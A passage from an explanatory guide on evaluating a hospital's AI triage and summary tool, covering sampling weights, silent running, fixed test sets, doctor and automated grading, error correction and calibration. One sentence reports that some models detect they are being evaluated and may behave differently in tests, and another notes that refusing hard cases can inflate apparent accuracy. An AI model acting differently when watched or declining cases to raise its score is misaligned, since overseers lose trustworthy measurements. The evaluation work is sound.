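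Weighting removes the bias, but this design still isn't particularly good for measuring sensitivity. The estimate depends heavily on ten missed patients, so the confidence interval around 87.8% is wide. If the reviewers had found eleven, the figure would have been 86.7%. A simple random sample of 2,000 visits would have contained about twelve missed patients and given roughly the same precision. The extra flagged visits mainly improve the estimate that 55% of flags are correct.

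To measure sensitivity more precisely, the group should check more of the visits where misses are likely. Suppose that 4,000 of the unflagged visits ended in a hospital admission, and that these include 200 of the 245 missed patients. If reviewers checked 750 of those visits and 750 of the other unflagged ones, they would find about 38 missed patients instead of ten. They can't skip the other 32,800 visits, because the estimate would then leave out the 45 missed patients among them.

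*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI, used a similar approach. In the pilot, human reviewers checked 120 of the 223 passages that the models had marked positive, 21 of the 37 borderline ones (where at least one model had voted positive), and only 59 of the 1,740 with no positive votes. For the later audit of 800 more passages, the researchers saved the selection probabilities and weights for each small sampling cell. The hospital group should save the same information with its grades, since next year's team can't reconstruct the weights from the sampled visits alone.

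### Testing before launch

None of this is possible until the tool has real users. Before launch, evaluators can use historical records, synthetic cases or silent running.

Historical records are plentiful, cheap to obtain and often include known outcomes. The systematic review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (2026) found that 7 of 20 studies relied on them. Their main weakness is that a finished record may contain facts nobody knew when the patient arrived. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six language models triage conversations piece by piece, as a nurse would hear them. They measured agreement with the correct urgency level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The models had shown moderate to substantial agreement on completed records,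 but did worse at all five points where the researchers tested them during the conversation. The best model reached 0.295, compared with 0.887 to 0.929 for three expert clinicians.

Most of those conversations were AI-generated, so the size of the gap could differ in a real emergency department. The hospital group can avoid the worst of the problem by retrieving each note as it stood at triage, before a doctor added to it. It should also use its own records, because in the emergency medicine review only three of seven childhood pneumonia models performed acceptably across sites.

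Synthetic cases, which people or AI models invent, can cover situations that the records rarely contain, without putting any patient's privacy at risk. But invented patients can combine traits in ways that real patients seldom do. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) drew each patient's characteristics independently, and two simple checks flagged 12 of its 1,200 test cases (1%) as clinically implausible, such as patients under 40 with three or more risk factors for heart disease. That rate is tolerable, but two checks are unlikely to have caught every implausible case.

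Synthetic conversations are also often too tidy. Clinicians in Shah and colleagues' study described synthetic consultations as polished, with perfect turn-taking, while real ones had interruptions and changes of subject. They recognised synthetic cases 86.4% of the time but also mistook real cases for synthetic ones 36.5% of the time, so they were less able to tell the two apart than the first figure suggests. A more serious problem is that a test set can share the faults of the data that trained the model. The survey *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) warns that a model trained on synthetic messages may do worse on real text in ways that a synthetic test can't detect.

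The clearest measurements of how testing on prepared cases differs from testing with real people come from a trial of AI models as medical assistants for the public. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the trial's data one step at a time.

| Test condition | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| Complete case, written by doctors | 95% |
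| Single question, written by patients | 83% |
| Conversation over several turns | 64% |
| Trial participants using the AI model and deciding for themselves | 34% |

The first 31 points of the fall come from less complete, less orderly inputs, which evaluators could have included in the test. The other 30 come from what people did with the answers, which no choice of test cases would have revealed. Raman and colleagues caution that the size of each step depends on the order of the steps and may not apply elsewhere. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old now.

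The original trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, also replaced its participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients identified the right condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the people did. They were also unnaturally consistent about where to seek care, with all ten attempts right or all ten wrong in 26 of 30 scenarios. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. The hospital group can use synthetic cases to check that the tool recognises a rare poisoning, but should report them separately and never include them in a weighted estimate, since they don't represent any number of real visits.

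### Silent running

Silent running, in which nobody sees the tool's output, captures notes as nurses write them, with the hospital's current mix of patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for measuring local accuracy, differences between patient groups and the expected number of alerts. It also avoids a problem that begins at launch, when a flag can lead to early treatment that keeps the patient from deteriorating. An evaluator who judges urgency by outcome may then count that correct flag as a false alarm. But silent running can't show whether the flags help anyone.

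Systems often perform worse in silent running than in earlier tests. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a system that searches clinical notes for the side effects of cancer immunotherapy. On 263 old notes from a curated collection, it detected current side effects with an F1 score of 0.92. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed events and false detections. When the team ran the system silently for three months on 884 new notes, its F1 score for current side effects was 0.72.

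The two scores don't measure exactly the same thing, because the 0.72 combines labels for severity, cause and certainty. But each type of label had scored 0.92 or 0.93 on the old notes, so combining them probably explains little of the fall. Gallifant and colleagues point instead to differences in the new notes, which clinicians had written years later, in different templates, about a wider range of patients. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. A stronger model might do better on the new notes, but the hospital would have to test it on them to find out.

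Other silent trials had very different results:

- A model for detecting obstructed kidneys in children, described in *The silent trial*, fell from 90% to 50% on a measure of ranking (AUROC) where 50% is no better than chance. It labelled every kidney in the trial as obstructed, which gave it a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.
- A model for predicting missed MRI appointments, in *From prediction to practice*, fell only from 0.65 to 0.61 on the same measure over 13 months and 5,882 appointments. The researchers partly blamed a changing mix of appointments.
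- A model for predicting how long children would stay in a heart unit, in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, did about as well over six months of silent running as on its test set, with an accuracy of 77.6%.

A hospital therefore can't just subtract a standard amount from a vendor's figure, or expect the vendor to have done a live trial. Lunde (2026) found that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices cleared in the United States had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. If the hospital group has time for only one test before launch, it should be silent running, for long enough to include nights, weekends and every site. The group still needs a baseline from the first month of real use, because nurses may write their notes differently once they know that the tool reads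 them.

### Why the baseline needs a fixed test set too

A live sample measures how well the system performs its actual work. But next year's sample will contain different patients, so a lower score could reflect harder cases, a worse system or both. A fixed test set keeps the cases the same, so if the score changes by more than the usual variation between runs, the system has probably changed.

Shah and colleagues ran seven versions of their system on the same 823 cases. The median score stayed between 83% and 84% through four versions with different prompts and output formats, then rose to about 95% when the team switched to newer models. Had each version been tested on new patients, it would have been hard to tell whether the models or the cases caused the improvement. Clinicians spent 919 hours writing and validating the grading criteria, but running and scoring another version then cost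 only about $3,600. The vendor's staff did part of the work and had an interest in showing improvement, but the difference between versions is still informative.

A fixed test set can't replace the live sample because it goes out of date. It won't contain next winter's virus or the patients of a hospital that joins the group in March. The fixed set doesn't have to match the real workload, so the group can start with a few hundred graded visits from the live sample, then add rare, dangerous cases and a few synthetic ones. The group reports results on this set separately from its estimates of real-world performance.

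The fixed set is useful only while its contents stay secret, because a model can score well by memorising any test cases that enter its training data. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn of this in medical benchmarks. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models predicted how well algorithms would perform on datasets. Their predictions were right 17.7% of the time for well-known public datasets and 11.7% for newly created ones, and seven of the eight models did worse on the new ones. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, although the new datasets may also have been harder.

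A score based on users' corrections is harder to interpret when the system is also trained on those corrections. In *KnowBench* (2026), the medical software company Knowtex reports a score of 97.99% from more than a million patient encounters, based on how little clinicians changed the system's drafts. Knowtex also uses this measurement to train the system. A system that learns from edits will tend to produce drafts that clinicians leave alone, but the score doesn't show whether they do so because the drafts are accurate or because the errors are hard to notice.

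The hospital group can store the test cases and reference answers outside the product, limit access to a few named people, and withhold the answers from the vendor. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the notes have to go there, so the contract should forbid the vendor from keeping them or training on them. The group should also exclude the test patients' other visits from any data it provides for training, since these may repeat much of the same history. A unique random string in each stored file would help a developer filter out a leaked copy, but only if the developer looks for it.

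The group's own staff can spoil the set even if nothing leaks to the vendor. If they adjust the prompt after each run until the failed cases pass, the score will rise even if the tool gets no better with new patients. They should use a separate set for development and keep part of the fixed set in reserve. If the score rises on the regular part but not on the reserve, the group should suspect a leak or that somebody has tuned the tool to the test.

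Rao and colleagues mention that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. Fixed test cases should therefore enter through the normal interface and look like ordinary notes. The live sample is less exposed to this problem because the group selects the cases after the tool has processed them.

### Privacy limits on using logs

Triage notes are among the most sensitive records an operator might want to sample. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, because the time of a visit and an unusual injury could identify a patient to anyone who read about the accident in a local newspaper.

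Hospitals have found workable ways to use real patients' data. Gallifant and colleagues obtained a waiver of consent from their ethics boards for the secondary use of patients' notes, because the research carried minimal risk and didn't alter care. Their annotators worked on a platform behind the institution's firewall. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of an AI tool that reads chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers anonymised the data, and the hospital trust could approve the trial as a service evaluation. In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent trials typically qualify for faster ethics review, but the board must also decide whether the system is a medical device. An operator should settle such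 questions before launch, since the logs may expire during a later legal review.

Privacy rules also affect who is in the sample. If patients can refuse the use of their records, those who refuse are missing from the sampling frame, and they may differ from the others in age, language or trust in the hospital. The group should at least count the refusals at each site and among flagged and unflagged visits, if the rules permit. It should also draw the sample before removing identifying details, because once ages, languages and arrival times are deleted, it can no longer stratify by them or compare results between demographic groups.

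The doctors can grade the notes inside the hospital's own systems, so that only the grades, weights and totals leave. The fixed test set is harder to justify, because the group wants to keep real notes for years and may have to send them to a vendor repeatedly. The group could ask the patients for consent, or have a clinician change the dates, places and other identifying details in each note. The clinician would then need to check that the correct answer hasn't changed, and the group would run both the original and altered notes through the tool once to see whether the changes affect the flags.

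## Establishing correct answers and checking the graders

After drawing its sample, the hospital group has to decide which of the 2,000 patients were truly urgent and which statements in the summaries were correct. The tool's measured accuracy depends partly on these reference answers. They usually come from later outcomes, existing records, source documents or expert judgement, and any of these can be wrong.

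### Where reference answers come from

Later outcomes seem the most objective source of correct answers, but they can take years to arrive. A bank can see whether a borrower repaid, and a hospital can see whether a patient went to intensive care. If a loan runs for three years, though, the bank may replace the model before learning how well it performed. The bank could instead count missed payments in the first six months, but the borrowers who miss an early payment are not always the ones who default.

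Many outcomes are visible only for the people the system selected. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A benefits agency that investigates only flagged claims will find no fraud among the rest, so its system will appear to have 100% sensitivity. The agency can investigate a random sample of unflagged claims, as the hospital group does with unflagged visits. To get the equivalent data, the bank would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default. If it won't, it should state that it knows the model's accuracy only for approved borrowers.

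Acting on the system's advice can also change the outcome. Early treatment can make a correct flag look like a false alarm. Conversely, if doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients a model predicts will die, more of them will die and the model will look more accurate. The hospital group therefore asks how ill each patient was on arrival, and uses later results only as evidence of that. For example, a scan at noon may show that a patient was already bleeding at nine.

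Existing records are cheap, but they reflect the habits of the people and institutions that made them. In the best-known example, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An evaluator who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. The hospital group would make a similar mistake if it treated the nurses' past decisions as correct, because any urgent patient the tool caught and the nurses missed would count as a false flag.

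Graders can check the summaries by comparing each statement with the triage note and the patient's record. They need the versions that the tool had, since someone may have corrected the record later. The documents can also be wrong. If an old record wrongly says "no known allergies", a summary that repeats it is faithful to its source but still dangerous. Whether that counts as a hallucination depends on the definition.

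No document settles whether a patient was urgent, so the group relies on doctors' judgement.

### Grading by hand

The doctors need a written rubric. Under the group's rubric, a patient is urgent if, given their condition on arrival, waiting more than 15 minutes for a senior doctor could have led to serious harm. The rubric includes borderline examples, such as chest pain with a normal heart trace. The doctors try it on 50 visits outside the sample, discuss their disagreements and revise the wording, which then stays fixed.

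Two doctors then grade each visit separately, without seeing the tool's flag or each other's answer. Blinding is easy to get wrong. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a test of AI models that recommend products and films, the form where people entered their labels also showed an automated grader's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls the human labels towards it. If the hospital's doctors could see the flag, the tool would probably look better than it is.

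When the first two doctors disagree on a case, a third decides. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to grade five language models' answers to 3,600 questions. Two physicians labelled each answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. They failed to reach a majority on 2,770 of the 18,000 answers, about 15%, and another physician's vote resolved 92% of those. The hospital group should also allow and count abstentions. Grading each of its 2,000 visits twice, at three minutes a grade, will take 200 hours.

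These are the doctors' grades for the 500 flagged visits:

| | Second doctor: urgent | Second doctor: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: urgent | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| First doctor: not urgent | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Total | 270 | 230 | 500 |

The doctors agree on 430 visits, or 86%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

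Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each doctor gave the same number of "urgent" grades but assigned them at random. The first doctors called 56% of the visits urgent and the second doctors 54%, so $p_e$ = 0.56 × 0.54 + 0.44 × 0.46, or about 0.505. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505), or about 0.72. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement.

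Kappa can be misleading when almost every case belongs to one category. Suppose that among the 1,500 unflagged visits, both doctors call the same six patients urgent, each calls another six urgent that the other doctor does not, and they agree that the remaining 1,482 are not urgent. Their agreement is 99.2%, but kappa is only about 0.50. In an extreme case from *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of human raters gave identical scores 97% of the time, but kappa was −0.01. Evaluators should report kappa with the raw agreement and the full table of rating counts.

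Each of the twelve disputed unflagged visits represents about 24.5 real ones, so the third doctor's decisions on them have a large effect on the sensitivity estimate. The third doctor calls four of them urgent, which gives the ten missed patients and the 87.8% sensitivity in the earlier calculation. The estimate would have been about 92% if the doctor had called none of them urgent, and about 80%, well below the group's 85% limit, if the doctor had called all twelve urgent. The group could send these visits to a larger panel, and either way should report how much the result depends on them.

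### The highest accuracy that can be measured

Disagreement among experts limits the score that even a perfect system can get. Suppose two doctors are each independently wrong with probability *e*. They will disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Disagreement on 14% of the flagged visits implies that *e* is about 7.6%, so a tool that was always right would agree with a single doctor only about 92% of the time.

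In some tasks, the limit is much lower. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings often differ by 30–40% or more. If physicians disagreed on 35% of yes-or-no grades, a perfect system would score about 77% against one of them, and an evaluator couldn't distinguish it from a system that had only learned that physician's habits.

Adding graders raises the limit. It would be about 98% for a majority vote of three doctors who are each wrong 7.6% of the time, though that is probably optimistic because doctors who trained together share some errors and borderline patients are hard for everyone. Comparing the system with an individual expert may be more useful. Philipp and colleagues compared each of ten physicians with the consensus of the other nine and found that they agreed on 88.3% of answers on average. A system that agreed with the panel 88% of the time would therefore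 be about as close to it as a typical member.

Dropping disputed cases inflates the system's measured accuracy, because these are usually the hard ones. It is better to report accuracy on all cases, and separately on those where the first two graders agreed.

### Automated graders

Doctors' time is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use automated graders, which are AI models that judge another system's outputs. The evaluator gives the grader the output, a rubric and usually a reference answer or source document, and the grader returns a label. The hospital group's grader receives one statement from a summary, along with the triage note and patient record, and labels the statement supported or unsupported.

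The broadest evidence from medicine is *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies. In the 13 studies compared on raw agreement between graders and experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. In the ten compared on kappa, the median was 0.78. In one study that resembles the hospital group's task, an automated grader checked 13,290 factual claims in accounts of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Agreement was 73% for mental health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective. Agreement also depends on which expert standard is used. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

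Many of the graders in the review were older models, such as GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better. In Philipp and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash was the best of nine graders, with a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for individual physicians. But the weakest grader had a kappa of only 0.327, and a vote among the best combination of five graders was hardly better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

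An automated grader's performance can vary as much between criteria as between models. For example, a grader that recognises false statements may still be poor at noticing that an allergy has been left out. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three automated graders assessed replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Their overall kappas against a human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, but kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five graders in which even the best reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends validating each criterion separately.

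Li and colleagues describe several recurring biases:

- a preference for the first of two answers, or for the longer one
- high marks for fluent or confident writing that contains errors
- invented flaws in the output under review
- sensitivity to small changes in the grading instructions
- worse performance in languages with less training data, such as Kinyarwanda

Evaluators can reduce some of these problems by randomising the order of answers, controlling for length and repeating the grading. They should also choose a grader from a different model family than the system under test. Philipp and colleagues had five models grade their own answers, and four rated them more favourably than graders from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Related models may also miss the same things. If the triage tool overlooks an unusual description of a stroke, a similar model reading the same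 note may overlook it too, so the group leaves the judgement of urgency to doctors.

Automated graders also rarely signal uncertainty by abstaining. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine automated graders abstained on no more than about 0.5% of answers, and Gemini 3 Flash never abstained.

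Lenient grading is more dangerous because it lets unsafe outputs pass. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed half of the user's last message from medical conversations and tested whether four AI models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, would recognise that information was missing. The same four models then graded the replies. On a blinded sample of 50, they rated 66–84% as appropriately cautious, compared with 52% for the stricter of two independent clinicians and 70% for the other. Because the second clinician's figure falls within the models' range, the size of the gap depends heavily on which clinician is used as the reference. The study was also small and had a single author, and many of the shortened messages were still answerable. Even so, excluding graders from the same provider as the model being graded changed which model appeared safest.

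An automated grader thus needs its own accuracy test, on the cases and criteria for which the evaluator will use it.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

Suppose the hospital group runs its automated grader on 10,000 statements from an early version of the tool, and the grader marks 6% as hallucinations. The grader misses some hallucinations and wrongly marks some sound statements, so the true rate may differ from 6%. To measure these errors, doctors and the automated grader both grade another 1,000 randomly chosen statements.

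| | Grader: hallucination | Grader: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: hallucination | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Doctors: supported | 29 | 931 | 960 |

The grader's sensitivity is 32/40, or 80%, and its specificity is 931/960, or 97%. If $\theta$ is the true hallucination rate, the grader marks statements for two reasons. It detects a share of the real hallucinations, $\theta \times \text{sensitivity}$, and it raises false alarms on some of the rest, $(1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$. The observed rate is the sum:

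$$\text{observed rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Collecting the terms that contain $\theta$ and solving for it gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the group's figures, the true rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. About 390 of the 10,000 statements are therefore hallucinations, and the grader marks 312 of them. It also marks 288 of the 9,610 sound statements, so nearly half of the 600 statements it marks are sound.

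False alarms matter most when errors are rare. The group's limit for hallucinated statements is 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, this grader would mark about 3.8% of statements as hallucinated, and a team that didn't correct the figure would conclude the tool was far over the limit.

The correction relies on the grader's sensitivity and specificity, which are themselves estimates from a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

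$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate among $n$ statements, $q_1$ is the grader's sensitivity, measured on $m_1$ hallucinations, and $q_0$ is its specificity, measured on $m_0$ sound statements. If the group treated 80% and 97% as exact, its 95% interval would run from 3.3% to 4.5%. Including all three sources of uncertainty widens the interval to 2.3% to 5.5%. Grading another million statements automatically would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. The formula omits the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues make for modest samples.

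The correction can produce impossible rates when there are too few human labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction can also fail because of its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. This is 0.77 for the hospital's grader but close to zero for a grader that is barely better than guessing, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calculated the denominator for graders that judged two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one grader's value was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models can be badly misleading, and in one of Fiedler's comparisons it made the more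 accurate model look clearly worse. The hospital group should therefore remeasure the grader's errors whenever the vendor changes the tool, because a new version may produce hallucinations that are harder to spot. The grader itself can also change over time.

Correcting the automated grades isn't always worthwhile. The doctors' 1,000 grades alone give an estimate of 4.0%, with an interval from 2.8% to 5.2%, which is narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is better than using the same number of human labels alone. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the advantage is greatest when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

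### Combining human and automated grades

Prediction-powered inference uses human grades to remove the bias from a large number of automated ones, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. For a mean, such as a hallucination rate, the formula is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \bar{A}_{\text{only}} + \left(\bar{H}_{\text{both}} - \bar{A}_{\text{both}}\right)$$

$A$ is the automated grade and $H$ is the human grade. Each is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and a bar means an average. The first term covers the statements with only an automated grade. The bracketed terms cover the statements with both grades, and their difference corrects for the grader's average error. In the hospital's example, the first term is 6.0%. Among the 1,000 statements with both grades, the doctors marked 4.0% as hallucinations and the grader marked 6.1%, a difference of −2.1 points, so the estimate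 is 3.9%.

This version gives the automated grades full weight even if they are poor. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, $\lambda$, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar{H}_{\text{both}} + \lambda\left(\bar{A}_{\text{only}} - \bar{A}_{\text{both}}\right)$$

The formula starts from the doctors' average, $\bar{H}_{\text{both}}$, and adjusts it for the difference between the grader's marking rate in the doctors' sample and its rate in the other statements. The grader marked a slightly higher share of statements in the doctors' sample (6.1%) than among the other 10,000 (6.0%). The doctors' sample therefore probably contained slightly more hallucinations than usual, so the formula lowers the doctors' average of 4.0% a little. The best weight here is about 0.47.

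| Method | Estimated hallucination rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grades, uncorrected | 6.0% | 5.5% to 6.5% |
| Automated grades, corrected for error | 3.9% | 2.3% to 5.5% |
| Doctors' 1,000 grades alone | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.9% | 2.6% to 5.2% |
| PPI++ | 4.0% | 3.0% to 4.9% |

The uncorrected grades give the narrowest interval, but the doctors' estimate is well outside it. PPI++ is about as precise as having doctors grade 1,570 statements, so the automated grader saves them from grading about 570. All these intervals are calculated as if the statements were independent, and would be wider if errors clustered in the same summaries.

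The saving depends on how closely the automated grades track the human ones. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six datasets from machine translation contests. They show that when automated scores are plentiful, the share of human grading saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and automated scores. In their tests, they measured this correlation on the difference in scores between two systems. A correlation of 0.9 would save about 81% of the human grading, and a correlation of 0.5 would save 25%. If the automated grades are uncorrelated with the human ones, $\lambda$ falls to about zero and the result is essentially the doctors' own estimate.

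Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of language models. They treated a random 10% of the votes, between 40 and 50 per pair, as the human grades and repeated this 1,000 times. With raw automated grades, the nominal 90% intervals never contained the true result for some combinations of models and grader. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were roughly a third as wide as those from the Rogan–Gladen correction. However, the PPI++ intervals still averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide, far too wide for any of the hospital group's limits.

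Prediction-powered inference works only if the human grades come from the same population as the automated ones. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the true rate differs between the two sets. The hospital group therefore can't combine January's human grades with June's automated ones, and doctors must grade a new random sample at each measurement. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work on the method also assumes that evaluators choose cases without regard to earlier results. If the doctors concentrate on statements that the grader marked, the group has to record each statement's chance of selection and weight the grades accordingly, as it does for the visits.

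## Measuring accuracy and its uncertainty

With its visits graded, the hospital group can work out how accurate the triage tool is. The share of patients classified correctly is not very informative, because only about 5% of patients are urgent and a tool that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. The group's tool finds about 1,760 urgent patients a month, but its accuracy is 95.8%, less than one point higher. The nurses, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, were 90% accurate, below the 95% they would have scored by flagging nobody.

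### Which measure serves which decision

These are the estimated totals for the tool's first full month, after weighting:

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,760 | 1,440 | 3,200 |
| Not flagged | 245 | 36,555 | 36,800 |
| Total | 2,005 | 37,995 | 40,000 |

Each useful measure divides one cell by a different total, and each helps somebody decide something different.

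| Measure | Calculation | Result | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1,760 / 2,005 | 87.8% | Whether the hospital can let unflagged patients wait |
| Specificity | 36,555 / 37,995 | 96.2% | How much doctors' time to set aside for false flags |
| Positive predictive value | 1,760 / 3,200 | 55.0% | How a doctor should respond to a flag |
| Negative predictive value | 36,555 / 36,800 | 99.3% | How far a nurse can rely on the absence of a flag |

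The last figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a tool that never flagged anyone would score 95% on it. Both predictive values depend on how common urgent patients are. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at a clinic where 2.5% of patients were urgent, the positive predictive value would fall from 55% to 37%. A vendor's predictive values from a busy trauma centre may therefore be a poor guide to how the tool would perform at a small hospital.

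Machine learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision", and often combine them in an F1 score. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, warns that F1 can hide low recall behind high precision, or the reverse. In triage, low recall would mean missed patients and low precision would mean wasted reviews, so the group reports recall and precision separately.

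### Calibration

Many tools also give a probability, such as "70% likely to be urgent". A tool is well calibrated if about 70% of the patients with that score turn out to be urgent. Suppose the group sorts the month's visits by the tool's stated probability:

| Average stated probability | Visits | Share actually urgent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,600 | 70% |
| 50% | 1,600 | 40% |
| 1% | 36,800 | 0.7% |

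A common summary averages the gaps between the first and last columns, with each row weighted by its number of visits. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, subtract this average from 1 to get a calibration score:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in row $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar{c}_b$ is the average stated probability and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that was truly urgent. The hospital tool gets a nearly perfect score of 0.989 even though it overstates the risk of every flagged group by ten points, because the 36,800 easy cases dominate this score as they do overall accuracy. The group should therefore report calibration among flagged patients separately, since doctors use those probabilities to decide whom to see first and where to set the flagging threshold.

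Good calibration is also not enough. A tool that gave every patient a 5% chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless. Rabanser and colleagues add a measure of discrimination, the share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. They also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

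Errors in the reference answers can particularly distort measurements of calibration, because a tool that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. When researchers at Princeton University removed known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, predictability scores, which include calibration, improved for almost every AI agent.

### Free text and refusals

The tool's summaries are rarely all right or all wrong, so graders may give partial credit, such as the share of required facts that a summary contains. For these scores, the standard error (the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one) is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, divided by the square root of the number of summaries. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models applied the formula for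 yes-or-no scores to fractional ones, which makes the uncertainty look too large. If 300 summaries averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 12 points, the correct standard error would be 0.7 points, but the yes-or-no formula would give 1.7.

Partial credit counts every missing fact equally, a drawback that matters more to patients. A summary with nine of its ten required facts scores 90% whether the missing fact is a postcode or an allergy. The group therefore keeps critical omissions as a separate pass-or-fail measure, as its plan requires.

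If an automated grader supplies the scores, the interval must also allow for the grader's errors. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated comparisons of equally good systems. With ratings on a five-point scale, tests on raw automated scores found false differences most often when the grader's agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". This is probably because better graders add less noise, so even a small remaining bias becomes statistically significant.

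Refusals need a rule too, because a system can raise its apparent accuracy by declining the hard cases. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) gave deferral its own category next to four triage levels, so that graders didn't have to force it into one of them. This keeps the information, but the evaluator still has to decide how deferrals affect the score. Suppose that among 400 urgent patients, a tool flags 340, misses 20 and returns "not enough information" for 40. Its sensitivity could be:

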